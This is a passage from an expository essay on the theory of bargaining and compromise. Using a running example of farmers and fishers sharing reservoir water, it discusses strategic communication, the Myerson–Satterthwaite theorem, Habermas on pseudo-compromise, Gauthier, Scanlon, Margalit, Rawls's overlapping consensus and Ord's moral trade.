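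*s* + *b* = (*r* + 2*s* + *t*)/4, which gives *t* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) + 4*b*.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With two intervals, the lower one has length 1/2 − 2*b*, which is positive only if *b* is less than 1/4. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the keeper has no reason to believe anything the farmers tell her, so she releases 0.5 whatever they say.

At a bias of 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths *l*, *l* + 0.2 and *l* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *l* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals won't fit, because the second, third and fourth would be at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 long, which adds up to 1.2.

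| What the fields need | What the farmers say | What the keeper releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "A little" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "A fair amount" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "A lot" | 0.733 |

The keeper learns less from a claim of great need than from a claim of small need, because the farmers are tempted to exaggerate. At the cut-off of 0.133, the farmers want 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300.

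The vagueness hurts the farmers too. With three intervals they lose 0.018 on average. If they could bind themselves to report *n* exactly, they would lose only 0.0025, the square of their bias. Promising to do so would not bind them, because nothing would make them keep the promise.

There is always another equilibrium, in which the farmers babble and the keeper ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the farmers learn *n*, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the keeper does better in it as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem.

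When interests conflict, the keeper can learn more from evidence she can check than from claims she can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can lie without penalty with models in which they can withhold information but not lie about it. Suppose each farmer has a soil gauge and can either show the keeper its reading or hide it. Farmers with the driest fields will show theirs. The keeper will then assume that anyone who hides a reading has wetter fields, so farmers with the next driest fields will want to show theirs too, and so on. In this simple case, she learns how dry every field is, even though the farmers are as biased as before.

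### Deals that fail although both sides would gain

Hiding one's wishes does harm mainly because the two sides can then miss deals worth making. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this is often unavoidable.

Suppose a fisher owns a day of August water and a farmer might buy it. The day is worth something between 0 and 100 to each of them, each knows only his own figure, and the two figures are independent. They should trade whenever the farmer values the day more. According to the theorem, no procedure whatever can meet all of these conditions at once:

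- Trade takes place exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.
- Each side acts in its own interest, given what it alone knows.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody from outside puts in money.

A fixed price of 50 meets the last three conditions. Neither side has to accept the price, and neither has any reason to lie about whether it's acceptable. But if the day is worth 90 to the farmer and 60 to the fisher, the fisher refuses to sell at 50, and they lose the gain of 30 that a trade would have produced.

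Giving each of them the whole gain from the trade would get them to tell the truth. The farmer would pay what the day is worth to the fisher, and the fisher would receive what it is worth to the farmer, so neither could improve his own price by lying. But if the day is worth 90 to the farmer and 60 to the fisher, the farmer pays 60, the fisher receives 90, and someone else has to supply the other 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no better-designed scheme removes this shortfall.

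They also worked out the best possible result without a subsidy when every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. The two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and they make about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Even if neither side is stubborn or irrational, they lose the rest by missing deals that would have benefited both a little.

The theorem applies only when the two sides can't be sure that there is anything to gain. If everyone knew that the day was worth at least 60 to the farmer and at most 40 to the fisher, a price of 50 would always work. The theorem also doesn't imply that most talks fail. But Nash's efficiency axiom seems much less reasonable when people have private information, because it assumes away the waste that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be unavoidable. Anyone who expects private bargaining to settle every dispute efficiently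 once ownership is clear makes the same assumption.

### What the models leave out

Most conflicts have more than two parties, and some of them may form coalitions. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) require the final deal to give a coalition at least what it could get by itself, but they don't subtract that amount as they would a single party's fallback. Suppose the farmers, the fishers and the miller are dividing the 100 units and would each get nothing alone. Nash's product gives them 33.3 each. If the farmers and the miller could secure 60 together, nothing changes, since they already have 66.7 between them. If they could secure 80, the split becomes 40 each for the farmers and the miller and 20 for the fishers. By contrast, every unit the farmers could get alone would raise their share.

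The models also leave out what the dispute is about. Nash treats the two sides' preferences over the possible results as essential information, but not the courses of action. Two disputes with the same payoffs therefore have the same solution, even if one is about water and the other about loot. Kıbrıs notes that this has drawn criticism. Real bargainers often talk about who was there first, who promised what and who would suffer most, but in these models none of that matters unless it changes a payoff or a fallback.

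The most serious omission from these models is Habermas's starting point, that argument may change what the parties want. In Nash's model, the bargainers' preferences are fixed. In Crawford and Sobel's, the keeper can change her mind about how dry the fields are, but nothing the farmers hear can change their bias.

Running the model again with the new wants gives odd results. Suppose the fishers convince the farmers that the salmon run matters, so that the farmers now count each unit the fishers get as worth a quarter of a unit to themselves. The fishers still care only about their own share. If the farmers get *x*, their payoff is *x* + (100 − *x*)/4, and Nash's product is largest at *x* = 33.3, so the farmers' share falls from 50 to 33.3. If they counted the fishers' water at half the value of their own, they would get none.

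The farmers would do better, even by their new standards, if they hid the change. A split that gives them 33.3 units of water and the fishers 66.7 is worth 50 to them. If they kept quiet and took half the water, the outcome would be worth 62.5 to them, 50 from their own half and 12.5 from the fishers'. Bargaining thus gives people a reason to hide that an argument has persuaded them, and perhaps a reason not to listen at all. This disadvantage disappears if both sides come to care about each other equally, because they then split the water equally again.

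When argument brings people's aims closer together, they can also tell each other more. If the farmers' bias fell from 1/4 to 1/20, the keeper could go from learning nothing to distinguishing three levels of need. Getting started is hard because people whose aims are far apart have little reason to believe the facts that might bring them closer, so the farmers and the fishers would do well to begin with the soil gauge.

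## When a compromise is fair

Under Nash's theory of threats, the fishers get ten extra units of water if they threaten to block the road to the market and the farmers have no threat to make in return. Both groups accept the result because each would do worse without it. Most people would still call it unfair. Nash's theory offers no way to judge whether they are right, because it takes each side's power as given.

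In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas sets two conditions for a justified compromise. The parties' power must be balanced, and the interests they negotiate over must not be generalisable. If either condition is not met, he calls the settlement a *pseudo-compromise*. The deal the fishers won by threatening the road is a pseudo-compromise because power was unequal. The deal that lets the farmers dump dip in alternate weeks would be one even if the groups were equally powerful, because everyone in the valley has an interest in clean wells.

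Habermas thinks balanced power matters because, without it, a norm that expresses no shared interest rests on force alone. If two groups are equally strong, neither loses merely because it is weaker.

He describes two ways law can help. The separation of powers is meant to keep parties evenly matched, so that they can compromise. Private law gives each person an area where she can pursue her own interests without anyone's consent, so she has less to compromise about. In the valley, a sluice with two locks keeps the parties evenly matched, and a household's legal title to its own well leaves it with less to compromise about.

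### Labour and capital

Habermas's main example is the settlement between labour and capital in the rich capitalist countries. Roughly, organised workers received higher wages and social insurance, while owners kept control of investment.

Habermas was answering the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who had written about the West German election of November 1972. Schelsky argued that politicians who promised "more democracy" were tacitly offering less freedom, because the will of the people becomes oppressive unless the separation of powers restrains it. Habermas replied that the Social Democrats were also asking for a separation of powers. Equal rights for labour and capital, their slogan, would have extended it to the economy, which had until then been closed to public argument.

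But he did not think equal strength was enough. Even a settlement between evenly matched unions and employers would be questionable if it kept people from testing by argument whether the interests on both sides really were particular. In wage talks, the two sides bargain over how to divide the firm's income. They might also share an interest in what the firm makes or how safely it makes it, but they won't find out if they only discuss pay.

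Habermas says that there is "certainly no lack of generalizable interests" in this area, but he doesn't name any there or explain why owners would come to accept them. So his example gives a reason to have the argument, but it doesn't show how it would end.

Anyone who calls the fishers' interest in August water particular is predicting how a free argument about it would end, so people have to argue before they can know that bargaining is appropriate. A negotiator's claim that his demands are irreconcilable is poor evidence, since he may make it only to get a better deal. Habermas concludes that democracy ranks above the separation of powers, because only public argument can determine where it belongs.

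Bargaining theory also gives a practical reason to argue before bargaining. Farmers who admit during bargaining that the fishers have persuaded them will lose water, so they are more likely to be candid before the offers begin. This helps only up to a point, since people who expect to bargain later will already be careful about what they concede. Failing to find a shared interest through argument doesn't prove that none exists, so both sides should be willing to reopen the settlement if someone finds one.

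According to Habermas, pseudo-compromises matter a good deal in complex societies, but historically they have not been the usual way to justify power. More often, rulers have claimed that the existing order serves everyone, whereas those who defend it as a compromise at least admit that there are two sides.

### Free riders and exploited parties

In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas adds three requirements. Everyone must do better under the arrangement than with no arrangement. There must be no free riders, who take the benefits without contributing. And nobody may be exploited, meaning that they contribute more to the common effort than they get out of it.

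Suppose the valley's dam needs mending, and the work will cost 90. The mended dam would be worth 60 to the farmers, 40 to the fishers and 20 to the miller. If they bear costs of 45, 30 and 15, everyone gains and the arrangement meets all three requirements. If the miller sends nobody because he knows the others will do the work anyway, he is a free rider. If the fishers do work that costs them 50, they are exploited.

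The ban on exploitation matters when someone has made the alternative to agreement worse. Otherwise it seems redundant, since a group that puts in 50 to get 40 would seem to be better off with no arrangement. Suppose the farmers will muddy the spawning beds, costing the fishers 25, unless the fishers do the work on the dam. The fishers gain by agreeing, because they lose 10 instead of 25. They are still exploited, provided that being spared an injury does not count as a benefit of cooperation.

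Even together, the three requirements rule out only the worst deals. If the dam is sound and nobody has to do any work, a split of 99 units of water to the farmers and one to the fishers meets them all. Habermas therefore relies mainly on the procedure. He holds that all parties should have an equal opportunity to put pressure on one another, so that every interest affected has an equal chance of prevailing. If they do, he thinks we may presume that the result is fair. Anyone who says otherwise has to show what went wrong.

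### Who decides the rules of the bargain

Habermas applies his discourse principle to the rules under which parties bargain. He can't apply it directly to what they agree on, because a threat is not a reason that could convince everyone in the same way. Van Ham (2018) explains in *Habermas, legitimacy and deliberation. Let us bargain!* that the parties may even act strategically, as long as all of them could accept the rules in a discourse. Goodnight similarly argues in *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* that the parties have to find the settlement fair, and that they can determine this only by arguing about it.

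The farmers and the fishers might agree that nobody may block the road or touch the spawning beds during the talks, that each group chooses its own spokesman, and that households which neither farm nor fish also get a seat because they drink from the river. Both groups could accept these rules for the same reasons even if no division of the water would satisfy them both.

Goodnight also distinguishes bargainers, who divide goods according to an informed assessment of their relative strength, from strategic actors, who deceive. That describes bargaining under good rules. Without them, as in the tariff negotiation Kıbrıs analyses, both sides have a reason to misstate how much they fear failure. So the valley's rules should also cover information, perhaps by having one engineer read the gauges for everyone.

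But the rules of bargaining also favor some parties over others. Suppose the fishers want the talks to end by the first of July because the salmon are coming, and the farmers want no deadline because they can wait. If the two groups bargain over the deadline, they need fair rules for that bargain too, and then fair rules for bargaining over those rules, without end. To stop the regress, Habermas has to hold that a question about fair procedure has an answer everyone can accept for the same reasons. That is plausible when the same groups will meet every summer and neither knows which of them will be in a hurry next time. It is less plausible when one group expects always to be the stronger, because its members would have to care about fairness for its own sake.

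### Correcting the starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier reversed Habermas's order in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to through bargaining and then have reason to keep. Because the outcome of a bargain depends on where the parties start, he first corrected the starting point. He adapted a condition from John Locke, under which nobody may improve his own position by making someone else worse off than she would have been without him.

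The bargainers then divide the gains by Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession. They measure each side's concession as a fraction of the most that side could have hoped to gain, and choose the deal that makes the largest fraction as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Gauthier used a story about masters and slaves to explain why a correction is needed. The masters are tired of paying for guards, so they offer to free the slaves if the slaves will go on serving them. Both sides gain, and the slaves accept. Once the guards have gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only to escape the whip. Gauthier concluded that rational people will not reliably keep a bargain that builds on past coercion. His argument works if the masters can't bring the guards back. If they can, the former slaves have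 a good reason to keep serving, and self-interest no longer explains what is wrong with the deal.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon left bargaining power out altogether. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He had explained in an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), that "unforced" excludes both coercion and cases in which someone has to give in because others can hold out for better terms.

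To apply the test, we compare the objections that individuals could make to each principle. In one of Scanlon's examples, a man trapped in the transmitter room of a television station is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as his, and the viewers may not add theirs together. Similarly, a fisher who would lose his living has a stronger objection than any farmer who would lose a second cut of hay, and the number of farmers makes no difference.

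The three approaches give different answers in the reservoir cases. In the first row below, only the fishers make a threat.

| Case | Fishers' share under Nash | Fishers' share under Gauthier | Scanlon's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fishers threaten to block the road | 60 | 50 | The threat earns them nothing |
| The dam leaks into the farmers' fields | 30 | 30 | The leak alone is no reason for unequal shares |
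| The fishers need the first few units most urgently | 33.3 | 38.2 | Their need counts in their favour |

Gauthier's correction removes the advantage that people get from injuring others. It does not adjust for the leak, because nobody caused it. The fishers still get less water because they need it more urgently. Gauthier also accepted that people who have nothing to offer others fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. This exclusion seems a decisive reason not to treat his theory as a complete account of fairness, though the theory may still help to identify unfair threats.

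Scanlon's test avoids these results but doesn't produce a figure. Two reasonable people may weigh a lost livelihood against a lost hay crop differently, and someone still has to set the sluice. The test seems better suited to judging the rules of a negotiation than to replacing the negotiation. Used that way, it comes close to Habermas's view, except that Scanlon lets one person do the reasoning alone.

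### A majority that could have everything

Suppose the forty farming households have the votes to build weirs on every tributary, but some fishers believe on principle that the river should have none. Do the farmers have any moral reason to leave one tributary without weirs if nobody can force them to?

In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005), the philosopher Simon May argues that moral disagreement does not by itself provide a principled reason to compromise. He distinguishes compromising from changing one's mind. If the fishers' view makes the farmers doubt their own, the farmers should revise it, and acting on the revised view is not a compromise. If it doesn't, the farmers still think the plan with the free tributary is worse, and other people's support doesn't make it any better. May accepts that there are often pragmatic reasons to compromise. The farmers may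 need the fishers' help next year, or accept half of what they want because they can't get the rest.

In *Democratic Respect and Compromise* (2017), the Danish political theorist Christian Rostbøll finds a reason to compromise in the respect that citizens owe one another as participants in ruling themselves. When a majority builds some of its opponents' concerns into a law, it treats those opponents as people who rule alongside it. This reason answers May's argument because it doesn't depend on whether the opponents are right or their policy is any good.

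May could reply that the fishers had an equal say because each had a vote. That is a fair answer where majorities change from one issue to the next. But in this valley, the same twenty-five households could lose every vote for a generation, and it would be odd to say that they had helped make those decisions.

In *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016), the German philosopher Fabian Wendt argues that people have moral reasons to accept arrangements that fall short of what they think just. One reason is peace, which may rest on only a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement people accept so that they can live together. Another is public justification, the value of arrangements that everyone can accept from their own point of view.

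Wendt's appeal to peace conflicts with May's position less than it seems, since May never denied that a worse law may be worth accepting to avoid something worse still. They disagree more deeply about public justification. Wendt thinks an arrangement is better in one respect if those who live under it can accept it, whereas May thinks their acceptance matters only for its effects. Rostbøll's reason seems the most useful to the fishers, because it holds even when they are too few to disturb the peace. It can't be a very strong reason, though, or a majority would owe something to opponents who wanted to do real harm.

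### Rotten compromises

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. He thinks nobody may make such an agreement, whatever the consequences of refusing.

Margalit's cases include the acceptance of slavery in the United States Constitution and the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. He thinks the Munich agreement was rotten mainly because they made it with Hitler. A similar transfer of territory to a decent government might have been merely a bad bargain.

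The slavery case shows why balanced power can't be enough to make a compromise fair. The northern and southern delegates had roughly equal power, and both sides got something they wanted. But the agreement harmed enslaved people, who had no delegates. Habermas could also condemn it, because his test includes everyone affected, and no enslaved person could have accepted the result in a free argument. Margalit reaches the same judgment more directly, since he only has to ask what kind of regime the agreement supports.

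Margalit deliberately keeps the category of forbidden compromises narrow. He wants to allow the many peace treaties that leave land with the wrong owner or let guilty people go free, because he thinks peace can justify giving up some justice. The absolute ban is harder to defend. A signer of the Constitution could say that refusing would have left slavery in place in a separate southern country. Margalit has to answer that taking part in maintaining cruelty matters even if the cruelty would go on anyway, which people who judge acts only by their results will not accept.

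### Power that is never balanced

In real disputes, one side usually has more money, more time or better speakers. If every settlement between unequal parties is a pseudo-compromise, hardly any settlement is justified.

A small difference in patience can have a large effect on how a deal is divided. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by one per cent for the farmers and by ten per cent for the fishers, who are living on credit. If the farmers make the first offer, they get (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 92 of the 100 units. If the fishers go first, the farmers still get about 91. The split is this uneven even though nobody threatened or deceived anyone and both groups took turns making offers.

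The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that such inequalities affect argument as well as bargaining. As van Ham reports, she denies that people can set their social differences aside when they enter a discussion. Groups with unequal power develop styles of speech that others value unequally, and smaller groups have less access to the media. A fisher may have every right to address the council, but the council may listen more carefully to people who talk like councillors. Fraser concludes that inequality has to be removed, because participants can't just agree to ignore it.

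Habermas's later account, in *Between Facts and Norms*, makes some allowance for this. He says that bargaining is meant for situations in which social power can't be neutralised as argument requires. He therefore asks that the parties have an equal chance to exert pressure, which people can sometimes arrange without making everyone equally rich. If a relief fund reduced the fishers' loss from delay to one per cent a round, the split would be almost even. A union's strike fund similarly reduces what workers lose during a strike.

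He also relies on publicity. As Van Ham explains his view, tactics that succeed behind closed doors fail in the open, and a bought opinion loses its credibility once people learn who paid for it. Van Ham doubts that this still holds online, where the source of a message can be very hard to trace.

Van Ham's own answer is that legitimacy is a matter of degree. A decision is more legitimate the more fully people have discussed all the views and interests it affects, and less legitimate for each group that goes unheard. This seems the best reply because it lets people compare two imperfect settlements and improve the worse one. But it gives up the strict distinction Habermas drew in 1973 between a compromise and a pseudo-compromise.

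### Agreement that hides a conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the search for consensus itself. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that every consensus is the temporary result of some group's dominance and excludes somebody. If the winners call it rational, anyone who still objects looks unreasonable. She wants political opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but not each other's right to defend them. She accepts that adversaries can compromise, but sees compromises as pauses in an ongoing struggle.

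Van Ham describes an internal objection to Habermas's theory that the political theorist Aletta Norval makes in *Aversive Democracy* (2007). On this account, Habermas gives rational consensus priority, then adds compromise because consensus often can't be reached. Norval argues that if a theory of consensus needs this supplement, we should reconsider the whole theory instead of continuing to treat compromise as second best.

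Norval also doubts that interests exist before people argue about them. She takes from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière the idea that a speaker who says "we proletarians" helps create the group he speaks for. The valley may have had no "fishers" before the quarrel over the sluice, only households that fished when they could. In that case, nobody could have asked the fishers in advance what they wanted. Norval replaces Habermas's test with a political struggle in which a group's demand becomes general by including other groups' interests. She adds that a group that ignores those interests is merely imposing its will.

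Van Ham replies that bargaining belongs in the theory because it depends on discourse to establish that the interests are particular and to justify the rules. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, since a theory can rank one way of settling disputes above another and still need both.

Habermas allows a compromise only where no shared interest is available, so he ranks it below consensus. Van Ham is therefore less convincing when he says that Habermas's preference for consensus only describes how people argue and does not make compromise second best. He is more convincing when he argues that an orientation towards consensus can simply mean being willing to give reasons and refusing to coerce people, without expecting agreement.

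Mouffe's objection also depends on more agreement than it appears to. She expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even though they interpret these differently. And to say that a consensus wrongly excluded someone, she needs a standard for when exclusion is wrong. Habermas has one, since he can ask whether those left out could have accepted the result.

Her warning still applies after an agreement. Once the council announces that the whole valley agrees on the water, a fisher whose catch falls the next year will find it harder to complain than if the council had called the arrangement a truce. The council could make complaints easier by publishing the objections along with the agreement and setting a date when the agreement lapses unless both groups renew it.

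## Agreements between consensus and bargain

Two neighbours agree to keep cattle off the riverbank in spring, one because mud gets into her well and the other because he thinks the otters have a right to the bank. Habermas would not call this a rational consensus, because they agreed for different reasons. It isn't a compromise either, since neither gave anything up.

Early theories of deliberation had little room for agreements between consensus and bargain. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge wrote in 2009 that the classic statements of these theories defined deliberation in opposition to negotiation. *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues, 2010) included four kinds of agreement that the classic definition had left out: convergence, incompletely theorised agreement, integrative negotiation and fully cooperative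 distributive negotiation.

### Agreeing on the result alone

In convergence, the parties have no fixed positions at the start. Suppose the valley needs a new bridge and nobody much minds where it goes. The mason tells the others where the rock is, the carter tells them where the road floods, and everyone ends up favouring the same spot. They may all favour it for the same reasons, or each may just find it handy, in which case the carter's support will last only as long as he uses the bridge.

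The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements in a 1995 article. In such an agreement, parties with different principles leave those principles out of the discussion and look for a particular decision they can all support. In one of his examples, people agree to protect endangered species. Some think humans have duties to other species, some want to keep ecosystems stable, and some hope to find new medicines.

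Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together and don't have time to settle moral philosophy first. Such an agreement also spares the losing side a defeat on the principles it cares about most. Its weakness is that it may not help with new cases. If a beetle turns out to have no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem, only those who believe in duties to other species still have a reason to save it. People who agreed to save the earlier species for different reasons can't use that agreement to decide what to do about the beetle, but people who had agreed for the same reasons could apply those reasons again.

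### The library window

In the 1920s, the American management writer Mary Parker Follett told the best-known story about integrative negotiation. In a small room in the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. He wanted more air, and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Opening the window halfway would have given her a draught and him very little air.

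The two readers began with opposed demands and told each other why they made them. Their reasons for liking the result still differed, and neither had to think the other's reason was good.

Few negotiators find an empty room next door. More often, the parties gain because they value the issues differently. Suppose the farmers and the fishers are dividing the August water. The crops need it early and the salmon run late, so the two halves of the month are worth different amounts to each group:

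| | Worth to the farmers | Worth to the fishers |
|---|---|---|
| Water in early August | 8 | 2 |
| Water in late August | 2 | 8 |

If they split the water evenly in each half of the month, the farmers get 4 + 1 = 5, and so do the fishers. If the farmers take all the early water and the fishers all the late water, each group gets 8. This is still a compromise, because each group gives up water worth 2 to it, whereas Follett and the other reader gave up nothing.

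Luban (1985) points out in *Bargaining and Compromise* that a larger total does not always leave both sides better off. Suppose the farmers hold out for all the early water and half the late water. They get 9 and the fishers get 4. The total is 13, up from 10 under an even division, which the fishers would have preferred. Luban adds that sometimes every efficient outcome has the same total. If each half of the month were worth 5 to both groups, they would have nothing to gain by trading, and any division that used all the water would add up to 10.

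Even when there is something to trade, the parties eventually run out of joint gains. Once the farmers and the fishers have 8 each, either group can get more only at the other's expense.

They also have to be honest about what they want, and bargaining discourages that. Suppose the farmers claim that early and late water are worth 5 each to them. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, the farmers would receive all the early water and 3/13 of the late water. This is actually worth about 8.5 to them and leaves the fishers with about 6.2. But if the fishers also claim to value early and late water at 5 each, the trade looks no better than splitting all the water evenly, and both groups may settle for 5.

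### A couple with two job offers

Some conflicts leave nothing to trade. Follett admitted this and gave the example of two men who want to marry the same woman. Mansbridge and colleagues discuss a couple in which one partner has a job offer in Chicago and the other in Boston. If they want to live together, at least one of them has to give something up.

In a fully cooperative distributive negotiation, the partners tell each other truthfully what each would gain and lose, make no threats, and look for a result that both think fair. They might choose Chicago now and let the partner who gave up Boston decide where they move next. Ordinary bargainers would instead exaggerate how much they wanted their own job, and one might hint that she could go alone.

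| Kind of agreement | What the parties start with | What they exchange | Do their reasons end up the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | No fixed positions | Facts about the options | Sometimes |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | Different principles | Proposals for a particular case | No |
| Integrative negotiation | Opposed demands | What each demand is for | Not usually |
| Fully cooperative distributive negotiation | Opposed interests | Honest accounts of gains and losses | On what is fair, yes |

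The couple's agreement is closer to Habermas's consensus than the word "distributive" suggests. Their interests in the two jobs remain opposed, but if both accept the rule that whoever gives way now chooses next time, and do so because it treats them equally, the same reason has convinced them both. Farmers and fishers could reach the same kind of agreement on a rule that water goes first to whatever would die without it. This would be harder for them than for the couple, because partners who love each other have less reason to take advantage of an honest answer.

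### When the balance of power shifts

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted to know when an agreement between people with different religions and philosophies would last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished a modus vivendi, which each party keeps because it suits the present balance of power, from an overlapping consensus, which each party supports for its own moral reasons.

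Rawls's example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where neither side could defeat the other, they accepted toleration as a truce, and either would have ended it after gaining the upper hand. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting toleration even if their own side became dominant. A believer might support it because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and an unbeliever because he thinks people should run their own lives.

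The same difference would show in the valley if the reservoir began to leak into the farmers' fields. Suppose the two groups have always taken 50 units each. Farmers who regard the equal split as a modus vivendi will reopen negotiations, since they would now get 70 under Nash's rule. Farmers who think equal shares are right will keep to the old split, because their reason for accepting it never depended on the state of the dam. Before the leak, an observer might not have been able to tell which kind of farmers they were.

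Rawls thought a modus vivendi could turn into an overlapping consensus. People who accept a truce out of caution grow used to it and come to value what it gives them. Most people's wider beliefs are loose enough for them to do this without feeling they have betrayed their religion.

In an exchange with Rawls in 1995, Habermas objected that an overlap between doctrines may show that a set of principles will be stable, but not that they are right. Each citizen checks the principles only against her own beliefs, and they might happen to fit everyone's. Rawls answered that the case for the principles rests first on ideas that citizens of a democracy already share, and that the overlap adds to it. That answer depends on how much citizens do share. But for judging whether an agreement will last, Rawls's test is more useful than requiring identical reasons. The farmers can have different reasons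 from the fishers, as long as the farmers' reasons would still hold if they became stronger.

By that test, *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) seems to misclassify one of its examples. It describes a utilitarian and a Hindu who join forces to promote vegetarianism for very different reasons, and it treats their alliance as a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. But neither would start recommending beef after becoming the stronger party, so their alliance looks more like one of Sunstein's agreements.

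### Agreeing about what the dispute is

People who can't agree on what to do may still agree on which views deserve consideration. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus. It is normative when people accept each other's values as legitimate, and epistemic when they accept each other's beliefs as credible. In preference meta-consensus, they agree on which options are available and how those options relate to one another.

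For example, farmers who want weirs on every tributary might accept that a wild river is a respectable aim and that the fishers' fears about silt are reasonable, though unproven. They might also agree that the valley has to choose between putting weirs on none, half or all of the tributaries, but they would still want them on all.

Agreement about the options can make a vote more meaningful. Suppose the valley has three groups of equal size:

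| Group | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers | None | Half | All |
| Millers | Half | All | None |
| Farmers | All | None | Half |

The farmers rank "half" last because they think half measures waste money. Two of the three groups prefer "none" to "half", two prefer "half" to "all", and two prefer "all" to "none", so whichever option the groups choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

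Now suppose that discussion leads everyone to see the options as a line from fewest weirs to most, and to like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Everyone keeps the same favourite, but the farmers now rank "half" above "none", and "half" beats each of the other options by two groups to one. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences have this shape, the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other option.

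In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) add a second aim for discussion, which they call inter-subjective rationality. Roughly, the more people share values and beliefs, the more they should tend to share preferences. If two households agree about what the river is worth and what weirs do to it, but vote on opposite sides, at least one may have misunderstood the proposal or be voting out of an old grudge.

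Meta-consensus doesn't end a dispute, so people still have to vote or bargain. It can also exclude people. If the council decided that only schemes that pay for themselves are legitimate, those who want no weirs would lose before any vote. Mouffe would recognise this as one group's dominance presented as consensus, and Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves warn that people should look closely at what a meta-consensus contains and how it came about.

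### Trade between moral views

People with conflicting values can sometimes make a trade that each thinks improves the world. Ord calls this moral trade, and defines it as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Neither has changed the other's moral views, but both think the arrangement makes the world better.

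Moral trade can work even between people on opposite sides of an issue. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports it. A colleague points out that their donations will largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

The deal makes sense even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Christopher would then expect the two donations together to do as much for gun control as $500 given to his side alone. He should prefer giving the $2,000 to Oxfam as long as he thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in his campaign.

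Sometimes no simple exchange appeals to both sides. Ord imagines two people who spend Sunday afternoons on separate good causes. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. They could take turns if the opportunity came up every week. If it came up only once, they could toss a coin, or the person whose project they chose could redirect some of her donations to the other's favourite charity.

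Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, though they could check up on each other or put down money that either would lose by cheating. Ord thinks that what people would have done without the deal is harder to police. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know whether he was. Ord also notes that, awkwardly for consequentialists, most of their theories would require them to break the deal once they had got what they wanted, unless someone enforced it or their reputations would suffer. A person who believes that promises bind regardless of consequences is therefore a better trading partner.

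People have tried to set up markets for such trades. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones to swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity, but it went offline before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

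A trade may also change someone's mind. Ord draws on Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. A few years without meat might make Paul more compassionate towards animals, even though Victoria's arguments never did.

### How far trade could go

In the second half of their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral trade on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human future, and a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. For example, people who care only about pleasure and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful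 and wise.

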